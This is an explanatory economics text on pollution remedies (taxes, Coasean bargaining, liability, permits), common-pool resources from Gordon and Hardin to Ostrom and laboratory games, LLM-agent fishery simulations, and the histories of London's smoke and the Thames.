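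## How taxes, bargaining and permits are meant to work

Several remedies would cut the factory's smoke in the earlier example from 100 units to the best level of 50. They differ in who pays and how much information they require.

A Pigouvian tax charges the polluter for each unit emitted, at a rate equal to the marginal damage at the best level of emissions. That level is 50 units here, where one more unit of smoke does 50 of damage to the neighbours, so the tax is 50 per unit. The owner now emits a unit only if it is worth more than 50 to the factory. Since one more unit is worth 100 − E when emissions are E, emissions stop at 50. The government doesn't have to know whether the cheapest way to cut emissions is a filter, a cleaner fuel or less output, because the tax gives the owner a reason to find out.

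The factory pays 2,500 in tax, although the remaining smoke does only 1,250 of damage, because the tax charges every unit for the harm done by the fiftieth, and the earlier units did less harm. The neighbours receive none of this money unless the government passes it on.

To calculate the figure of 50, the government needs to know both how much the smoke harms the neighbours and how much it is worth to the factory. It would need to know only the harm if it instead charged a rate that rose with emissions to match the damage, 1 for the first unit, 2 for the second and so on. The owner would still stop at about 50 units.

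### A deal between the factory and its neighbours

Coasean bargaining needs no tax. Suppose the law allows the factory to pollute, so emissions start at 100. Cutting them to 50 saves the neighbours 3,750 and costs the factory 1,250, so both sides are better off if the neighbours pay the factory any amount between those two figures to make the cut. Their combined gain is 2,500.

If the neighbours instead have a right to clean air, emissions start at zero. Going from 0 to 50 gains the factory 3,750 and costs the neighbours 1,250. This time the factory pays the neighbours, but the surplus is still 2,500 and emissions still end up at 50. The two sides would not agree to go further, because the neighbours would lose more from any increase than the factory would gain.

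The law still matters a great deal to the people involved. If they split the surplus equally, the payment is 2,500 in both cases. The factory finishes with 6,250 if it holds the right and 1,250 if the neighbours do, so the right is worth 5,000 to whoever gets it.

If finding the neighbours, negotiating and checking the chimney cost more than the surplus of 2,500, there will be no deal. Emissions will then stay at 100 if the factory holds the right, or at zero if the neighbours do. In this example those two outcomes are equally bad. If smoke did half as much damage, 100 units would yield a net benefit of 2,500 and zero units would yield nothing, so it would be better for the factory to hold the right. If smoke did twice as much damage, 100 units would mean a net loss of 5,000, so it would be better for the neighbours to hold it.

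### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase criticised economists for asking only how to restrain the party that does the harm. His best-known example is an English court case of 1879. A London confectioner had used a large mortar and pestle in the same spot for more than 60 years when a doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen. The noise and vibration kept the doctor from listening to patients' chests, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase argued that the harm was reciprocal, because protecting the doctor from the noise meant harming the confectioner, and there was no conflict until the doctor built the room. He concluded that the economic problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

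Coase then asks what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the rancher is liable, a third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd reduced from three steers to two, so the rancher gives up $3 by keeping the third. The third steer stays only if it earns more than $3 on top of its other costs, so the herd is the same size whether or not the rancher is liable.

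The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem, and many people took it as a claim that markets can deal with pollution by themselves. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists were more interested in the first four sections of Coase's article, which fill seven and a half of its 44 pages, than in the rest. The later sections drop the assumption that bargaining is free. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check what the other side does. These steps often cost so much that they prevent deals that would be worthwhile if bargaining were free. In *Notes on the Problem of Social Cost*, published in 1988, Coase complained that people had called the world without transaction costs "Coasian", when it was the world he had hoped to persuade economists to leave.

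In practice, legal rights affect how much smoke there is as well as who pays for it. Coase wanted economists to compare the arrangements actually available, including a merger of the two businesses, government regulation and doing nothing, and to count the costs of each. He believed that economists overestimated the advantages of regulation, but he thought it was particularly likely to help where many people are involved, "as is normally the case with the smoke nuisance". City smoke is therefore a poor example of a harm that Coase expected private bargaining to fix.

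Coase's analysis of harm as reciprocal concerns the value of what the two sides produce. It doesn't excuse the polluter, because it leaves questions of fairness open. The fishermen of Martinique could fairly object that they did not seek out the plantation that poisoned them. Two people can agree that the damage required the fishermen's presence and still disagree about who should pay.

Coase also uses reciprocity to object to Pigou's tax. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device to stop it costs $90, and the residents could spend $40 to avoid the damage by moving or taking precautions. A $100 tax would lead the owner to install the device. Without the tax, the residents would spend $40, and society would be $50 better off.

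The economist William Baumol replied that, under pure competition, efficiency requires only a properly chosen tax on the factory. *Notes on the Problem of Social Cost* rejects this reply, but the two positions are closer than they look. Baumol's tax gives the right answer if it equals the damage that remains after everyone has adjusted in the cheapest way. Here the cheapest adjustment is for the residents to move, which leaves no damage and therefore no tax. But to set the tax this way, the government must know that moving costs less than the device, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect such data.

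### Why deals fail

Suppose 500 households live downwind of the factory. Cutting the smoke to 50 units saves them 3,750 in total, or 7.50 each. If each contributed 5, they could pay the owner 2,500 and everyone would gain. But one household's 5 hardly affects whether the deal goes through, and if it does, those who paid nothing breathe the same air as those who paid, so each household does best by leaving the payment to the others. If the households instead hold the right to clean air, the factory needs the consent of all 500, and each can refuse in the hope of a larger share.

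A deal between only two parties can also fail if one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the neighbours act as one and want emissions cut to 50, but they don't know whether this would cost the factory 1,250 or 3,000 and think the two equally likely. An offer of 3,000 would certainly succeed and leave them 750 better off. An offer just above 1,250 would succeed half the time and leave them nearly 2,500 better off if it did, an average gain of nearly 1,250. So they make the low offer. If the true cost is 3,000, the owner refuses, even though the cut was worth 750 more to the neighbours than it would have cost the factory. An owner with low costs also has a reason to claim that they are high. Something like this seems to have happened in Denmark, where waterworks offered to pay farmers to change how they cultivated their land. The farmers knew their own costs better than the waterworks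 did and tried to get more than enough to cover them, which may have led the waterworks to break off negotiations.

When the victims have not been born, even the first of Coase's steps is impossible, because there is nobody to deal with. Chlordecone may remain in the soil of Martinique for centuries, and most of the people it will affect could not have bargained with the planters in 1980. A government or a trust can bargain for them, but then the outcome depends on how much the people running it care about people in the distant future.

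### Mugs and tokens

Even without these obstacles, the theorem depends on assumptions about how people behave. In *The Coase Theorem*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) include the assumptions that changes in wealth do not alter people's choices and that people will strike mutually advantageous bargains when there are no transaction costs.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested the Coase theorem with coffee mugs in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They gave mugs to a random half of their subjects and let the owners sell to the others in a market. Because the mugs were given out at random, the people who liked them most should have been spread evenly between the two groups, and about half the mugs should have been sold to non-owners who valued them more than their owners did. In every market, fewer mugs sold than expected. In one experiment, the median owner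 wanted $5.75 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25.

High transaction costs could have produced the same shortage of trades, so the experimenters ran a second kind of market, in which people traded tokens worth a sum of money the experimenters had set for each holder. Kahneman and colleagues report that tokens changed hands about as often as theory predicts. The market itself evidently worked, so ownership is the likelier explanation. People seem to value a thing more once they own it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. The effect persisted when subjects had opportunities to learn. *Experimental Tests of The Endowment Effect*, co-written by the experimental economist Vernon Smith, found that the gap between buying and selling prices can shrink while too little trade still takes place.

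If people value clean air the way they value the mugs, the amount of smoke depends on who owns the right to clean air, even when bargaining is free. Suppose neighbours who hold the right demand two and a half times as much for each unit of smoke as they would have paid to avoid it, roughly the ratio for the mugs. The two sides then agree on about 29 units of smoke instead of 50. That figure is not a forecast, since a mug is a small thing that people can easily do without. The results for tokens are somewhat encouraging for schemes in which firms trade with each other, because a permit, like a token, is worth a definite sum to its holder.

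### Liability and direct regulation

A court can make the factory pay for the harm it does. If compensation equals the full damage, E²/2, the owner takes the neighbours' losses into account and again chooses 50 units. The government can also forbid more than 50. In theory, every remedy gives the same amount of smoke and the same total gain, but the money is divided differently. In the two rows for bargains, the parties split the surplus equally.

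| | Factory | Neighbours | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5,000 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 50 per unit | 1,250 | −1,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Bargain, factory holds the right | 6,250 | −3,750 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Bargain, neighbours hold the right | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Full liability | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Legal limit of 50 units | 3,750 | −1,250 | 0 | 2,500 |

The factory's owner would much prefer a legal limit to a tax, but would most prefer a bargain in which the neighbours pay. This may help explain why polluters who accept that their emissions must fall still fight over the method.

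Liability works only if the victims can prove who hurt them and by how much. Coase quotes a judge in a nineteenth-century case in which fumes from a nearby chemical works had discoloured coconut matting. The judge thought the matting maker would have a claim "if it can be traced to the neighbour". Tracing the damage is feasible with one chemical works nearby, but a patient with lung disease in a city of ten thousand chimneys cannot trace the illness to any one of them. If victims can prove only half of their losses, the polluter counts only half the damage and still emits too much.

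Full compensation can also remove the victims' reason to protect themselves. In an example from *Notes on the Problem of Social Cost*, ranchers could prevent crop damage for $80 and farmers could prevent it for $50. If they can't bargain and the ranchers are liable, the ranchers spend $80 and the farmers do nothing. Without liability, the farmers spend $50, which is $30 less. If the costs were swapped, liability would be the better rule, so a legislator who doesn't know the costs can't tell which rule to write.

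Direct regulation requires no lawsuit or bargain, and inspectors can sometimes enforce it even when they can't measure the harm. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Regulators can't meter what seeps into the ground, so they can't tax it by the unit, but an inspector can easily see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. The disadvantage is that one rule has to cover many different cases. Coase adds that the officials who write such rules are fallible, work under political pressure and face no competition.

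### Prices or quantities

If the government has perfect knowledge, a tax of 50 and a limit of 50 have the same effect. Weitzman asked which does less damage when the government has misjudged the cost of cutting pollution and can't quickly correct the mistake.

Suppose cleaning is more expensive than the government thought, so that each unit of smoke is worth 20 more to the factory than expected, at 120 − E. Emissions stay at 50 under a limit of 50 but rise to 70 under a tax of 50. The best level can be anywhere from 50 to 70, depending on how fast marginal damage rises. In each row of the next table, marginal damage is 50 at 50 units of smoke.

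| Rise in marginal damage per extra unit | Best emissions | Loss under the tax | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 55 | 450 | 50 |

The tax works perfectly if every unit of smoke does the same harm, because the factory pays for exactly that harm and can decide whether the smoke is worth it. But the tax is dangerous if damage rises steeply, because a modest error about costs then allows a lot of very harmful smoke. An error of 20 in the other direction gives the same losses. The original factory is in the middle row, where the two methods do equally badly.

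Weitzman's general formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is σ²(c − d)/2c², where c is how fast the marginal cost of cleaning rises as the factory cleans more, d is how fast marginal damage rises with emissions, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost. The tax is better if c is larger than d, and the limit is better if d is larger. A larger variance increases the advantage of whichever method is better. The formula is exact when marginal cost and marginal damage are straight lines, as they are here, and an approximation otherwise.

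Uncertainty about the damage does not by itself affect whether a tax or a limit works better. Under either method, the factory responds to its own costs and not to the neighbours' health, so a mistake about the damage hurts both equally. The exception is when costs and damage move together. If cleaning tends to be expensive when smoke is most harmful, a tax allows more smoke at the worst time, which favours a limit.

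Weitzman gives the example of a river becoming just too dirty for swimming. Benefits may change very rapidly at that point, so a limit is safer than a tax. More generally, *Prices vs. Quantities* suggests that a badly chosen price can be disastrous more often than a badly chosen quantity. Having many polluters with different costs favors a tax. A single tax makes those who can clean up cheaply do most of the cleanup, whereas a government that sets a separate limit for each polluter has to guess which ones can do so.

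Tradable permits are meant to fix the total amount of pollution while lowering the cost of reaching it. Suppose two factories must each cut 10 units of smoke. Each unit costs the first factory 20 to cut and the second 60, so together they spend 800. If they can trade, the first can cut all 20 units for 400 and sell 10 permits to the second. At a price of 40 per permit, each factory is 200 better off, and the total amount of smoke is the same as without trading. The United States applied this principle, called emissions trading, to sulphur from power stations.

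The saving is real only if a unit of smoke does the same harm wherever it comes from. If the second factory stands next to a school, the trade moves smoke to where it does more harm. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the rules set an exchange rate between them based on their expected marginal benefits. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, shows that letting firms save permits for later years or borrow from future ones need not be an improvement. In the model, firms learn their future costs well before regulators do, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than permits that firms can shift between years.

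### What every remedy needs

All of these remedies need someone to measure the harm, someone to establish who causes it, and someone with the power and motive to act, but they assign these jobs to different people. Under a tax, the government does all of them. Under liability, the victims have the motive to act and provide the evidence, and the court has the power. In a bargain, the two sides do these jobs themselves, but still rely on a court to decide who holds the right and to enforce the contract.

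A remedy can therefore fail for different reasons. The Danish waterworks had a motive and money to spend but did not know the farmers' costs. A city dweller with lung disease may know exactly what the illness costs but not whose smoke caused it. France had the power to ban chlordecone years before it did. Motive is the hardest of these requirements to show in a diagram, and economists usually assume a government that wants the best level of smoke.

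Whether a harm gets measured also depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to measure it. The banana growers, for example, had no commercial reason to study lobsters. *Notes on the Problem of Social Cost* adds that nobody will collect the information needed for a deal that is too costly to make. Someone other than the polluter then has to pay for a study before anyone can set a tax or bring a lawsuit, and the people who would gain most from the study may not yet know that the smoke makes them cough.

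## Many users of one resource: theory and laboratory experiments

The factory in the earlier example harmed neighbours who had no part in its business. In a shared fishery, each boat both causes and suffers harm, because every boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Even if no fisherman has a mistaken objective and each pursues his own well, together they may ruin a fishing ground that a single owner would maintain.

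### Gordon's fishery

The economist H. Scott Gordon gave the standard account in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation at sea reflected fisheries' lack of economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of fishing.

Suppose fishermen put in E units of effort in total, where a unit might be one boat working for a week. Each unit costs 20 in fuel and wages and brings in 120 − E, because each boat catches less when more boats are fishing. The profit on each unit is therefore 100 − E, and total profit is E(100 − E). A sole owner chooses 50 units and makes the largest total profit, 2,500.

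Suppose nine independent fishermen divide those 50 units equally, so that each earns about 278. If one of them adds a unit, his own profit rises by about 43 and the other eight lose about 44 between them, so the group loses 1. Each of the others has the same reason to add a unit.

One more unit of effort earns a fisherman 100 − E, but it also lowers his earnings on the e units he already puts in by a total of e, so he stops when e = 100 − E. With n identical fishermen, total effort E is then 100n/(n + 1). Under open access, new boats keep arriving as long as fishing is profitable, so total effort reaches 100.

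| Users | Total effort | Total revenue | Total profit | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 67 | 3,556 | 2,222 | 1,111 |
| 9 | 90 | 2,700 | 900 | 100 |
| 99 | 99 | 2,079 | 99 | 1 |
| Open access | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Two fishermen together lose a ninth of the profit a sole owner would make, and nine lose nearly two-thirds. If the price of fish is fixed, revenue is proportional to the catch, so fishermen under open access use twice the effort of a sole owner and land about 43% less fish. Total profit follows the same formula as net benefit in the factory example, and a charge of 50 per unit of effort would again bring effort under open access to the best level.

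The model has no fish stock that carries over from one year to the next, so it shows wasted money and labour but not whether the fish survive. It also makes sole ownership look slightly better than it is, because an owner who cares mostly about this year's income may deplete a slow-growing stock even without competitors.

### Hardin's open pasture

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) asks the reader to imagine a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets its full value but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin acknowledged that the arrangement might work for centuries while wars, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and cattle down. A long period without overgrazing is therefore weak evidence that a pasture's rules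 are sound, since there may have been too few cattle to test them.

Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin's idea was not new. Hardin acknowledged that Lloyd had made the same point in lectures in the 1830s, but did not mention that the economists Gordon and Anthony Scott had published the theory in the 1950s. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's article "conceptually flawed" because Hardin blames the exercise of free will in a world with limited room, and so favours coercion, whereas the earlier economists had looked at property rights. The diagnosis affects the remedy, because if the problem is that nobody can keep newcomers off the pasture, a private owner or a village with the right to exclude people might solve it as well as a government could.

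### Commons with rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom accepted that a pasture open to all may well be ruined, but she objected that many shared resources are not open to all. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes how her team read more than 500 case studies to find the few that recorded who used a resource, under what rules and with what results. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed themselves, 18 performed well. These counts refute the claim that users of a shared resource are always trapped into ruining it, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all commons succeed, because scholars choose which places to write about.

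Better evidence comes from Nepal, where Wai Fung Lam studied 150 irrigation systems, some run by farmers and some by the government (reported in Ostrom 2002, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*). The farmers often built with mud, trees and stones, while many of the government systems used modern engineering. After allowing for differences in terrain and other conditions, Lam found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food.

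Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules that went with success. Her team recorded 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, such as when and how much they could harvest, but none worked everywhere. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. She called them design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
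2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more from the resource contribute more to its upkeep.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who check on users and on the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
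8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups work within larger ones.

The mild first penalty differs from the one in a theory popular among economists, in which users cooperate because a single violation would end cooperation for good. Ostrom's team found no group that used this threat.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed Ostrom's principles, and two-thirds supported them. This is a fairly good result for principles drawn from past cases, but the direction of cause is unclear. Settling disputes quickly and cheaply may keep a fishery healthy, but disputes are also easier to settle when there are plenty of fish.

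### When users organise

Ostrom explains whether a group will adopt rules by comparing what each user would gain with three costs: negotiating the rules, changing how one works, and monitoring everyone. In Gordon's fishery, nine fishermen who agreed to limit themselves to 50 units would each earn 278 instead of 100. Each would accept the agreement if his share of the costs were less than 178. With 99 fishermen, the gain is only about 24 each, and there are many more people to monitor. A larger lake would have more to share, so the number of users alone doesn't determine whether a group will adopt rules.

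The field evidence on group size is mixed, and it comes from groups far smaller than the population of a country. Shui Yan Tang found no relation between the number of users and performance in 37 farmer-governed irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users, and Lam found none in systems with up to 475 users. Arun Agrawal found that the smallest groups using forests in the Indian Himalaya were less able than middle-sized ones to do the monitoring their forests needed. Ostrom suggests that performance probably rises with group size and then falls.

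The evidence for monitoring is stronger. In a study of 178 groups of forest users, the groups that monitored more had denser forests, even after the researchers controlled for how much users depended on the forest and how well they were organised.

Stable membership helps because people who expect their grandchildren to fish the same waters have a reason to spare young fish, while a company with boats in several oceans can deplete one place and move on. New settlers may learn the local rules, but their arrival often leads to disputes about what the rules mean and makes enforcement more expensive.

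Timing is a more awkward problem, because users see little reason to organise while fish are plentiful or once they are nearly gone. They tend to act only after they notice serious scarcity, which may be too late if the decline is sudden. Reliable and cheap information about the state of the resource makes early action more likely. Ostrom doesn't expect most groups to succeed, and says ocean fisheries and the atmosphere come closest to the older, gloomier theory.

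### Eight people and a shared fund

Field studies can't separate the effect of talking from the effects of trust, wealth or good soil. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tried to separate them in the laboratory, using a game with the structure of Gordon's model (*Covenants with and without a Sword*, 1992).

In each round, eight people received tokens and could put them into a private investment with a fixed return or into a shared one, where each token earned less as the group put in more. The group would earn the most with 36 tokens in the shared investment. Game theory predicts 64, or 8 each, because then nobody can gain by changing only their own investment. At 64, the group would get 39% of the possible gain, almost exactly the share that eight independent fishermen would get in Gordon's fishery.

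People with 25 tokens each did worse, earning only 21%. The experimenters then let some groups talk face to face, let others pay a fee to fine one another, and combined the two. Nobody enforced the agreements people made by talking.

| What subjects with 25 tokens could do | Share of possible gain | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
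| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines already in place | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote for a system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Promises that nobody enforced more than doubled what groups earned, although in theory they should have had no effect. Fines without talk left people poorer than no fines at all, because they fined one another too much, a few of them seemingly in revenge. The 90% figure needs some care because it covers only the groups that voted for fines, and people who vote for fines may be more willing to cooperate in the first place.

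Talking did more than help players find the best plan. Ostrom cites an experiment in which Robert Moir simply told the players which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They changed their behaviour for one round, then went back to overusing the resource. Besides knowing the best strategy, the players seem to have needed promises from one another and a chance to scold anyone who broke them.

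The number of tokens also mattered, although theory predicts that it shouldn't. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 34% without talking and 99% when they could talk before every round. Ostrom compares the 10-token groups to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and the 25-token groups to farmers with chainsaws. Having more tokens made cheating more tempting and agreements harder to keep.

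Later work supports the finding about communication more than the one about fines. In a different version of the game, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* finds that informal agreements raised cooperation and yields, but letting people punish one another did not, whether or not they could also talk.

### A shared risk of loss

Overfishing reduces fishermen's income gradually. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied a sudden loss instead. Six players started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. The money from successful groups paid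 for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

If everyone gives €2 per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. At 10%, refusing to pay is sensible for players who care only about money. At 90%, everyone would be much better off meeting the target, but each player would prefer the other five to pay for it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version of the game, and only about half the groups met the target.

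The players at least knew exactly how much they needed. If they had known only that the amount needed to avoid disaster was somewhere between €60 and €180, an extra €2 would have changed the odds very little, and they would have been more tempted to leave the payment to others.

Talking helps in this kind of game too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt and what they expected did better, though committed free riders ignored the messages. Real climate negotiations, however, take place between governments rather than individuals. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play for them, with the result given in the title.

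### From small stakes to real resources

Subjects in the token experiments left with $15 to $25 after about an hour. With stakes this small, researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same, so the experiments are good evidence that talking causes people to cooperate.

There is some evidence that the results also hold for people who depend on a real resource. Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a similar game in Colombian schoolhouses with more than 200 forest users and got broadly the same results as with students. In Brazil, Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that fishers who gave more in a laboratory game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

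Ostrom also describes an experiment that compared talking with regulation in ten Colombian villages. People in five villages could talk to each other. The other five villages had no talking but had a rule limiting how long each person could spend in the forest. Each person had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected and faced a penalty for going over the limit. The villagers under the rule took more than those who talked. Ostrom's explanation is that outside rules can crowd out people's willingness to hold back. The rule may also have been too weak, since people who broke it usually weren't caught.

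None of these games lasted decades or let players lobby for an exemption, as the planters of Martinique did. The players also knew from the start how their choices affected what everyone earned, whereas fishermen in Martinique had to find out that a pesticide was poisoning their catch. And it is easier to trust seven people in the same room than millions of strangers. Ostrom thinks the laboratory groups that could not talk, which did very badly, roughly resemble large, unorganised groups using an international commons.

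### Language models as fishermen

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in the same position in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and for factories that pollute a river.

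Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested never kept the resource going for the full twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. Agents running on Llama-3-70B used up the resource in the first month and ended with an average of 20 units each, when restraint would have given them 120. Talking helped these agents as it helps people, cutting overuse by 21%. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a newcomer joined, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate then fell to 33%.

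Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. In one test they prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which includes the largest total catch the lake can sustain. Moir's human players received similar help and soon ignored it. The 2024 models therefore seem to have failed partly for lack of foresight, which better models should overcome. Better foresight won't remove the conflict, though, because every fisherman in Gordon's model foresees the result and overfishes anyway.

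These models are old, and more recent work suggests that ability alone isn't enough for cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes groups of agents that defeat their own purposes by overusing a shared energy supply. It also cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed even when they gave up nothing by coordinating. Published tests also tend to cover older systems than those in use. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with GPT-4.1 and three other models from 2025 or earlier.

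We also should not treat the agents as substitutes for villagers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a comparison with twenty datasets of human behaviour, which even the strongest models matched only modestly. These simulations are better evidence about how AI agents might treat a shared resource.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives agents something like Ostrom's third principle. Five agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, the lake can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to expel someone, which would have saved the rest, but almost always voted against those laws. Ostrom's comparison of costs and benefits might explain this, since any agent could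 be expelled. But the agents also voiced ethical concerns, and many people would vote the same way on ethical grounds.

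## Air and water: how long visible pollution went uncorrected

Pollution that people could see or smell often took generations to correct, even though it should be among the easiest kinds to correct. Its victims know that something is harming them and have a fair idea what it is. Everyone in Victorian London noticed the smoke, whereas fishermen may not notice that a stock is shrinking until it is nearly gone.

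| Case | Early complaint | Early measurement | First effective law | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | 1661 | 1912 | 1956 | 1960s |
| Sewage in the Thames | 1827 | 1855 | 1858 | 1870s in central London, 1970s downstream |
| US industrial smoke (Donora) | about 1918 | 1949 | 1970 | 1970s onwards |
| US rivers (the Cuyahoga) | 1881 | 1968 | 1972 | 2019, when regulators judged the fish safe to eat |
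| US acid rain | 1970s | 1963 | 1990 | 1995 onwards |

The length of each delay depends on where we start counting. Nearly three centuries passed between the complaint of 1661 and an effective law against London's smoke. But good evidence that smoky fogs killed people dates only from the 1870s, about eighty years before that law.

### London smoke

In his 1661 pamphlet *Fumifugium*, the writer John Evelyn complained to Charles II that coal smoke was ruining Londoners' lungs and proposed moving the smokiest trades out of the city. In 1821 Parliament made it easier to prosecute the owners of smoky steam engines, and in 1853 it required London's furnaces to consume their own smoke as far as practicable. Owners could often escape a fine by pleading that they had done what was practicable. More seriously, these laws did not cover fires in private houses, which produced much of the smoke.

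As in Gordon's fishery, one household acting alone could achieve almost nothing. If it gave up coal, it would have had a colder room and the same dirty air. Voters also liked their open fires, and for most of the nineteenth century they had no affordable alternative. Official returns showed that deaths jumped during the fogs of 1873 and 1880, and a committee formed in 1912 began to measure how much soot fell on the city. Neither kind of evidence persuaded Parliament to regulate household fires.

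Starting on 5 December 1952, cold, still air trapped smoke over London for five days. The Ministry of Health estimated that about 4,000 more people than usual died in the weeks that followed. Deaths stayed high until the following February, and the ministry blamed influenza. In 2001, Michelle Bell and Devra Davis concluded that influenza could explain only a fraction of those later deaths, and put the total at about 12,000. The two estimates differ mainly in how long a period after the fog they cover.

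Even then the government was reluctant to act. Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, privately suggested appointing a committee so that ministers would look busy. The committee reported in 1954 that household fires produced nearly half of the country's smoke, and Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative backbencher, introduced his own bill to force the government to act. The Clean Air Act of 1956 let councils ban chimney smoke in designated areas, and public money covered at least 70% of the cost of converting a household's grate.

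A similar fog in December 1962 killed hundreds of people instead of thousands. The Clean Air Act probably explains only part of the difference, since London's smoke had been falling before the act passed in 1956 as households switched to gas and electricity. Londoners were also richer than earlier generations, which may have mattered as much as the law. The act worked partly because by then most people could stay warm without coal.

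Traffic has since replaced coal as a main source of London's dirty air. WAM's *Dirty air kills eight million deaths worldwide in 2023, costs $8.1 trillion* (2026) cites an Imperial College London study of the city's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of the most polluting vehicles. Deaths linked to toxic air have fallen by about 40% since the city introduced the zone and other clean air measures.

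### The Thames

In 1827 a pamphleteer complained that a London water company was drawing its supply from the Thames close to the mouth of a sewer. Flush toilets then made the river worse by sending it waste that had previously gone into cesspits. In July 1855 the physicist Michael Faraday dropped pieces of white card into the water from a boat and reported in a letter to *The Times* that they vanished from sight before sinking an inch.

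Joseph Bazalgette, the engineer of London's Metropolitan Board of Works, already had a plan to build large sewers along both banks of the Thames to catch the waste before it reached the river. The national government could veto the scheme, and it argued with the Board over the cost and where the sewers should empty. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench from the river filled the Houses of Parliament, which stand on its bank. Parliament then took eighteen days to pass a bill that freed the Board from the veto and let it borrow £3 million.

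In terms of the single-owner test, the people who could authorise the sewers had begun to suffer from the lack of them. In Martinique, the people with the power to help the fishermen did not share their losses. According to CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, the fishermen barricaded the port of Fort-de-France some twenty years after chlordecone had gone out of use, to protest how slowly the government was helping them.

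Many politicians who voted for the sewers believed the smell itself spread disease. They were wrong, but the sewers still protected people by keeping waste away from drinking water. Cholera last struck London in 1866, in a part of the East End that the new system did not yet fully serve.

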